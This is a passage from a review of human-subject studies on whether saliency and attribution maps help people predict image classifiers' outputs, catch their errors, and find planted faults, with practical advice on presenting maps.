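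One reason given for preferring attribution-based confidence to plain confidence is that earlier work had found plain confidence poorly calibrated. For example, fewer than 90% of predictions made with 90% confidence might be right. But a poorly calibrated score can still rank right predictions above wrong ones. If a network gave every right prediction a probability of 0.99 and every wrong one 0.95, it would be badly overconfident about its errors, yet its confidence would perfectly separate right predictions from wrong ones. Showing that attribution-based confidence is better at detecting failures would require comparing how the two scores rank ordinary right and wrong predictions.

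Like Chapagai and colleagues, who cite their work, Ademola and Bodhani combined the quality of an explanation with confidence. Their 2026 preprint used the combination on chest radiographs to decide when to defer to a person. The gains were marginal, and the preprint used only one data set. *Answer or Defer?* (2026), a study of confidence on brain scans, notes that methods for deciding when to defer generally fit their scores on data similar to the data they will be used on. DenseNet-121's results show why that matters for maps. Adding enrichment made almost no difference on new patients from the training hospital, but the same formula made results measurably worse in Hanoi.

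## What people detect when they are shown maps

Chapagai and colleagues reduced each map to a single number, and a person looking at the map might notice something the number doesn't reflect. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 experiments on what people can do with maps. Maps sometimes improved performance, but they often made no difference or even reduced it. The choice of attribution method had surprisingly little effect.

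Maps helped more often when people had to work out something about the network, such as what it would predict, than when they had to classify the picture themselves with the network as an assistant. In tasks about the network, maps usually helped only on pictures the network got wrong, whereas in classification tasks they usually helped only on pictures it got right. These results give little reason to expect that a map will help a doctor catch a network's wrong diagnosis.

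### Predicting the network's output

If people understand how a network works, they should be able to predict what it will do with a new picture. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) tested this with 64 people who had a technical background. The network was a VGG-16 that labels the objects in a photograph. Participants saw 14 pictures and predicted whether the network would detect a cat in half of them and a horse in the other half.

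To learn how the network behaved, participants saw twelve similar training pictures with its results: six correct detections, three missed animals and three false alarms. Half also saw LRP maps of these pictures. Nobody saw a map of the picture they had to judge.

Participants who saw maps predicted 60.7% of the network's outputs correctly, compared with 55.1% for those who did not (p = 0.045). Showing the network's scores for the example pictures had no significant effect. Both groups did worse than someone who always answered "yes", who would have been right 71% of the time because the network reported the animal in ten of the 14 pictures. Participants could not know that proportion.

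Participants had the most trouble predicting the network's mistakes. Across all participants, predictions were right for 79.4% of the correct detections, 46.9% of the false alarms and 36.7% of the missed animals. The paper's conclusion gives 49.2% for false alarms and 43.8% for missed animals, apparently because it covers only participants who saw maps. If so, and if the two groups were the same size, participants without maps were right about roughly 45% of the false alarms and 30% of the missed animals, and the groups did equally well on correct detections. The maps would then have helped only on pictures the network got wrong, which fits the pattern in Müller's review.

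Alqaraawi and colleagues caution that their design does not support conclusions about separate kinds of outcome, because they did not fully balance the order of the pictures and included none in which the network had correctly found no animal. But participants clearly overestimated the network's accuracy, expecting it to be right in 67.3% of cases when it was right in only 42.9%.

The maps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. When participants listed the features they thought the network used, 83.9% of those listed by people with maps were things a map can highlight, such as legs or an outline, compared with 54.6% for people without maps. But knowing that a network uses a horse's legs is not enough to predict its output, because the map does not show how far the score would fall if the legs were hidden.

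Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a larger experiment of this kind with 1,150 participants and three tasks:

- telling huskies from wolves, with a network that relied on the background, such as snow or grass;
- telling two families of leaves apart, which non-experts cannot do by the leaf's shape;
- telling kit foxes from red foxes, which a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet often confuses.

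Each participant saw five pictures with the network's predictions and, depending on the group, maps from one method. The participant then predicted the network's output for seven new pictures without maps. Each participant completed three of these rounds. The network had misclassified half the animal pictures, so participants who simply named the animal they saw would do badly.

The team measured the usefulness of a method by comparing people who had learned with its maps to people who had learned without any:

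$$\text{Utility} = \frac{\text{share of outputs predicted correctly after learning with maps}}{\text{share predicted correctly after learning without maps}}$$

For the huskies and wolves, people who had learned with Grad-CAM averaged 82.5% over the three rounds and people without maps averaged 61.6%, which gives a utility of 1.34. A utility below 1 means people did better without maps. One control group saw maps that show what tends to catch the eye in a picture and contain no information about the network.

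| Maps shown while learning | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Eye-catching regions (control) | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad helped significantly with the huskies and wolves. The gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients helped significantly with the leaves. No method helped with the foxes. The methods also ranked differently across tasks, possibly because Grad-CAM's coarse blobs are enough to show that a network uses the snow, whereas the veins and edges of a leaf require a finer map.

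The result for foxes is less conclusive than it looks. People without maps predicted only about 60% of the outputs and did not improve from the first round to the last. The network may not have followed any rule that a person could learn from fifteen pictures, in which case no explanation of those pictures would have helped much.

### Guessing the label of a known mistake

Someone who already knows that a prediction is wrong might use a map to understand the mistake. Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, tested a simple version of this with 150 online workers. They showed each worker an ImageNet picture and its correct label, said that a computer had mislabeled it, and asked the worker to pick the computer's answer from five options. Some workers also saw five maps of the picture, made with Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and Extremal Perturbation,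 which searches for the small part of a picture that best preserves the class score.

The maps made people worse at the task. In one experiment, workers with maps picked the right option 73% of the time and those without maps 81%. The two groups saw different pictures, and most workers took part in both. A stricter experiment used the same 200 pictures for two separate groups of workers, and the result was 63% with maps and 73% without. The team had sorted the mistakes by their probable cause:

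| Probable cause of the mistake | Pictures | Correct without maps | Correct with maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network used only part of the object | 44 | 52% | 57% |
| It labelled another object in the picture | 20 | 71% | 74% |
| It confused two things that look alike | 112 | 84% | 66% |
| It relied on the background or scene | 18 | 59% | 41% |
| The official label was wrong | 6 | 77% | 67% |

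Mistakes between classes that look alike account for nearly all of the overall loss. The design probably contributed to this, because the four wrong options were random ImageNet classes. If the network has mistaken one kind of dog for another and the other options are a teapot, a bridge, a violin and a bus, people can pick the label without a map, and showing them five maps can only distract them. The task also did not ask people why the mistake had occurred. A map could help an engineer see that the network had relied on the scene, even if it did not make the label easier to pick from a list.

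Even so, it is surprising that maps did harm when the network had relied on the background, since Colin and colleagues found them most useful for this kind of fault. The group of 18 pictures is small, but the two tasks also differ in an important way. People who learned about huskies and wolves saw the same background cue in picture after picture, whereas Shen and Huang's workers had to interpret each mistake on its own.

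### Accepting or rejecting a prediction

In practice, people most often need to decide whether to trust a prediction whose correct answer they do not know. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, asked 320 lay people to accept or reject the labels that a ResNet-34 gave to pictures from ImageNet, or to pictures of dogs of 120 breeds. Everyone saw the picture, the predicted label, the network's confidence, a short definition of the class and three typical pictures of it. Each participant also got one of the following:

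- nothing more;
- a Grad-CAM map;
- an Extremal Perturbation map;
- a heatmap from a separate program that finds the most prominent object in a picture and knows nothing about the classifier;
- the three training pictures of the predicted class that were most similar to the picture, as measured by the classifier's own features.

A third of the pictures had correct labels and a third had wrong ones. The rest were adversarial, which here means that the team had altered the pixels very slightly to make the network fail. These are the average percentages of correct decisions:

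| Shown in addition | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Most prominent object | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three nearest training pictures | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, the nearest training pictures helped most, and the three kinds of heatmap did not differ significantly. On dog breeds, Extremal Perturbation and the nearest pictures both made people significantly worse at judging labels. Two thirds of the labels were wrong, so rejecting every label would have been correct about 67% of the time, and every group judging dogs did worse than that.

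Most predictions are right in practice, so the team also estimated the results for ordinary pictures by weighting each kind of picture by how often it naturally occurs. For ImageNet, a rule that accepts every label with a confidence of at least 0.55 would be right 80.8% of the time. People who saw the confidence but no heatmap reached 84.8%, and heatmaps raised this to as much as 88.8%.

This is one of the better results for heatmaps, but it is weak evidence for attribution. All three kinds of heatmap beat the rule by about six to eight points, including the one unconnected to the classifier. People shown that heatmap also rejected more labels than the others, which helps whenever the network is wrong. The benefit may therefore come from drawing people's attention to the object or making them more cautious, rather than from showing how the network reached its answer.

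On ordinary dog pictures, people shown heatmaps or only the model's confidence did worse than a simple rule based on that confidence, which was right 81.1% of the time. People shown the nearest training pictures were right 82.9% of the time. But when the dog pictures were adversarial, confidence alone worked best, because the nearest training pictures often showed a breed almost identical to the real one. A lay person who compares them with the dog being classified sees a close match and accepts the wrong label.

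Nguyen and colleagues also tested eleven machine-learning researchers on ImageNet. The six who saw nearest pictures were correct in 76.7% of their decisions, and the five who saw Grad-CAM maps were correct in 68.0%. The groups were tiny, but the result gives no sign that expertise makes heatmaps more useful for this task.

In this experiment, people could judge the label from what they knew about the object. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) hid the labels in *HIVE* to isolate the effect of the explanation. They ran 19 studies with 50 participants each, covering Grad-CAM and three kinds of network designed to be easier to interpret.

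In one task, participants saw one explanation at a time and judged whether the prediction was right. With Grad-CAM maps of birds, they believed 72.4% of the right predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. If 80 of 100 predictions were right, people who judged this way would accept about 58 right predictions and 13 wrong ones, so 81% of the accepted predictions would be right, compared with 80% if they accepted everything. The difference was larger on ImageNet pictures, where participants believed 70.8% of the right predictions and 55.2% of the wrong ones.

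In the other task, participants saw four maps of the same picture, each for a different class, and had to choose the one for the correct class. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Participants chose the right map 71.2% of the time when the network had classified a bird correctly, but 26.4% of the time when it was wrong. The team also asked them which class the network had predicted, and for the wrong predictions they answered correctly 53.6% of the time. So participants could learn something from the maps about which class the network had predicted, but almost nothing about whether the prediction was correct.

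Telling people the true class of ImageNet pictures slightly lowered their accuracy with Grad-CAM. Kim and colleagues suggest that people who are told the class choose the map that best covers the named object, which may not be the map for the class with the highest score.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises these studies for asking people to rate vague qualities on a fine scale, because people use such scales very differently. This is a reason for caution about the confidence ratings in the single-map task, but it matters little for the four-map task, where participants only had to choose one map.

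An experiment with 35 neurosurgeons does not support the idea that medical specialists get more out of a map than lay people do. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that the surgeons read 25 brain scans first without help, then with a network's prediction, and then with the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% when the map was added, but this last increase was not statistically significant. The order may even have favoured the maps, since the surgeons had had the most practice by then.

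### Working with a biased or faulty model

The experiment with huskies and wolves suggests that people can learn from maps that a network relies on the background. But in the studies by Adebayo and colleagues, people did not reliably reject a network that used a shortcut, and a large experiment with clinicians also had disappointing results.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states to diagnose patients with respiratory failure from written cases and images. About half received the model's predictions with an image-based explanation, and the others received the predictions alone. Press reports give different numbers of participants, with 457 in Belli's *Study* (2023) and 572 in AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

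The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a study in which some of the predictions shown to clinicians came from deliberately biased models. A sound model raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.4%, while the biased models seriously lowered it. The explanations did not help clinicians recover from this decline, even though they clearly highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

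This result is worrying for attribution maps because they showed the model using the wrong part of the image, and the people viewing them were trained to read such images. But each clinician saw only a few predictions and was there to diagnose patients rather than audit a model. Someone in that position may blame the software for an odd highlight and move on.

Engineers who are looking for faults have a better chance of finding them. In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) gave 18 machine-learning practitioners an hour each to judge whether a network that classifies ten species of bird was ready for use. The researchers had planted several faults. In the training pictures, for example, every Gila woodpecker appeared with a cactus, and no other species did. Participants could look at SmoothGrad maps, a table of which species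 the network confused, tables of named features such as "cactus" or "red crown", and notes on how experts recognise each bird.

On average, participants identified 3.5 faults along with a sensible remedy, and the most successful found seven. Those with experience in computer vision generally found more, but three experienced participants, whom the team left out of its plots, found fewer than two. These three did not want to look for faults by examining the features the network uses. Beginners who found one fault or none often did not know where to start.

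Participants concentrated on species that the network often got wrong, and rarely considered that it might get a species right for a bad reason unless the researchers prompted them. Some found such a shortcut by accident, when maps of correct predictions appeared next to the mistakes they were investigating. Others found one by reading through the tables and wondering why "water" or "branch" should identify a bird.

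Participants also drew wrong conclusions from maps. Some assumed that any feature the map highlighted in a correct prediction must be valid, and that the features behind a wrong prediction must be irrelevant. One decided after a few pictures that the network relied too much on colour, then looked only for pictures that confirmed this and stopped searching for other faults.

The study had no comparison group without maps, so it cannot show how many faults the maps helped to reveal. Participants also used other tools, and several faults would have been hard to understand from maps alone. For example, the network had learned to identify pine grosbeaks by the red color of the males, so it misclassified the yellow females. A map that highlights the bird's body looks reasonable for either sex.

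### Why maps help with some tasks and not others

Colin and colleagues think the maps failed with the foxes because a map shows where the evidence is but not what it is. For example, a map can highlight a fox's ears without showing which property of the ears the network uses. This does not matter for the huskies and wolves, because a highlight on the snow is informative in itself.

They tested the idea by measuring how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes look, using a program that approximates human judgements of similarity. The maps tended to be less useful when the regions were more alike, and for the foxes the similarity was high with every method. The correlation is strong, but it comes from only three tasks that differ in many other ways. "Where but not what" is a plausible explanation, but another possibility is that the fox network was harder to understand.

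A second difficulty is that a plausible map makes viewers more likely to agree with the network. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, people who saw an explanation tended to accept more of the network's labels, except for those shown the most prominent object. Heatmaps often covered the main object whether the label was right or wrong. A viewer who checks whether the network "looked at the dog" will therefore find that it did and may take this as support for the label, even though the map would also cover the dog for nearly every wrong breed.

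Some evidence does not appear in a map. Alqaraawi and colleagues found that maps were of little use when the classifier missed an animal, because they usually highlighted very little. A map cannot mark a horse's head that is outside the frame, though a person can see that it is missing. The team also suspects that maps may draw attention away from causes that affect the whole picture, such as contrast and lighting.

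Maps seem to help people detect model errors best when the highlighted region is obviously irrelevant and the viewer sees the same thing in many pictures. The result with clinicians suggests that people also need to be looking for a fault in the model, or at least have a reason to treat the highlight as a warning.

### Automatic scores are a poor guide to usefulness

Choosing a method by its automatic scores did not work in the three studies that checked it. Researchers would like to choose this way because experiments with people take effort.

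Nguyen and colleagues measured the correlation between people's accuracy and how well the maps located the object. It was between 0.15 and 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, depending on the measure, and between −0.12 and 0.07 for Grad-CAM on dogs and for Extremal Perturbation on both collections. They included only pictures that the network had classified correctly, so the comparison does not show whether better localisation helps people reject mistakes. But Kim and colleagues also found almost no relation between localisation and either people's confidence in a prediction or the map they chose out of four.

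Unlike localisation, which measures plausibility, the deletion test measures faithfulness. Colin and colleagues found only a weak relation between a method's deletion score and its usefulness to people. If anything, methods with better scores were less useful, and some of those with the best scores were among the least useful.

Faithfulness matters, but a faithful map can still be too complicated for people to use or irrelevant to what they want to know. The deletion test can rule out a bad method, but only an experiment with people can show whether a method helps them.

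### How to present maps

These studies support some practical advice, although few of them tested ways of presenting maps directly.

The strongest advice is to use maps to learn about a model, not to approve single predictions. An auditor should see many pictures of the same class together, including misclassified ones, because people learned that a network relied on the background in that setting. The display should also include correct predictions, because Balayn and colleagues' participants tended to ignore them and shortcuts are easiest to miss there.

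For decisions about single pictures, the network's confidence and a few similar training pictures are usually more helpful than a heatmap. When classes look alike, as many dog breeds do, people may mistake a close match with the predicted class for proof. Showing examples of the runner-up class as well would probably help, but Nguyen and colleagues did not test this.

A short warning next to the map can also help. In a study by Balayn and colleagues, some participants reconsidered their conclusions after the researchers warned them that a feature can lead to a correct prediction without being valid. A sensible warning for a hospital would be that the highlight shows what the program used and that wrong predictions often have normal-looking highlights.

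Text can partly identify the features in the regions a heatmap highlights. Practitioners unfamiliar with birds used the named features to interpret the maps and tables of features to check whether a suspicion held for more than a few pictures. Nearly all of them still preferred pictures to text, so it makes sense to show the map first, with the names beside it.

Anyone planning to give maps to users should first compare people who have the maps with people who see everything except the maps. Without the second group, researchers can easily credit the maps with an improvement that came from the predictions, as the neurosurgeons' results show. The test should include a realistic number of wrong predictions and count how many of them people accept. It can be inexpensive with lay participants. Kim and colleagues paid $70 for a study of Grad-CAM with 50 people, and Colin and colleagues put the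 cost of testing one method on one task at about $50.
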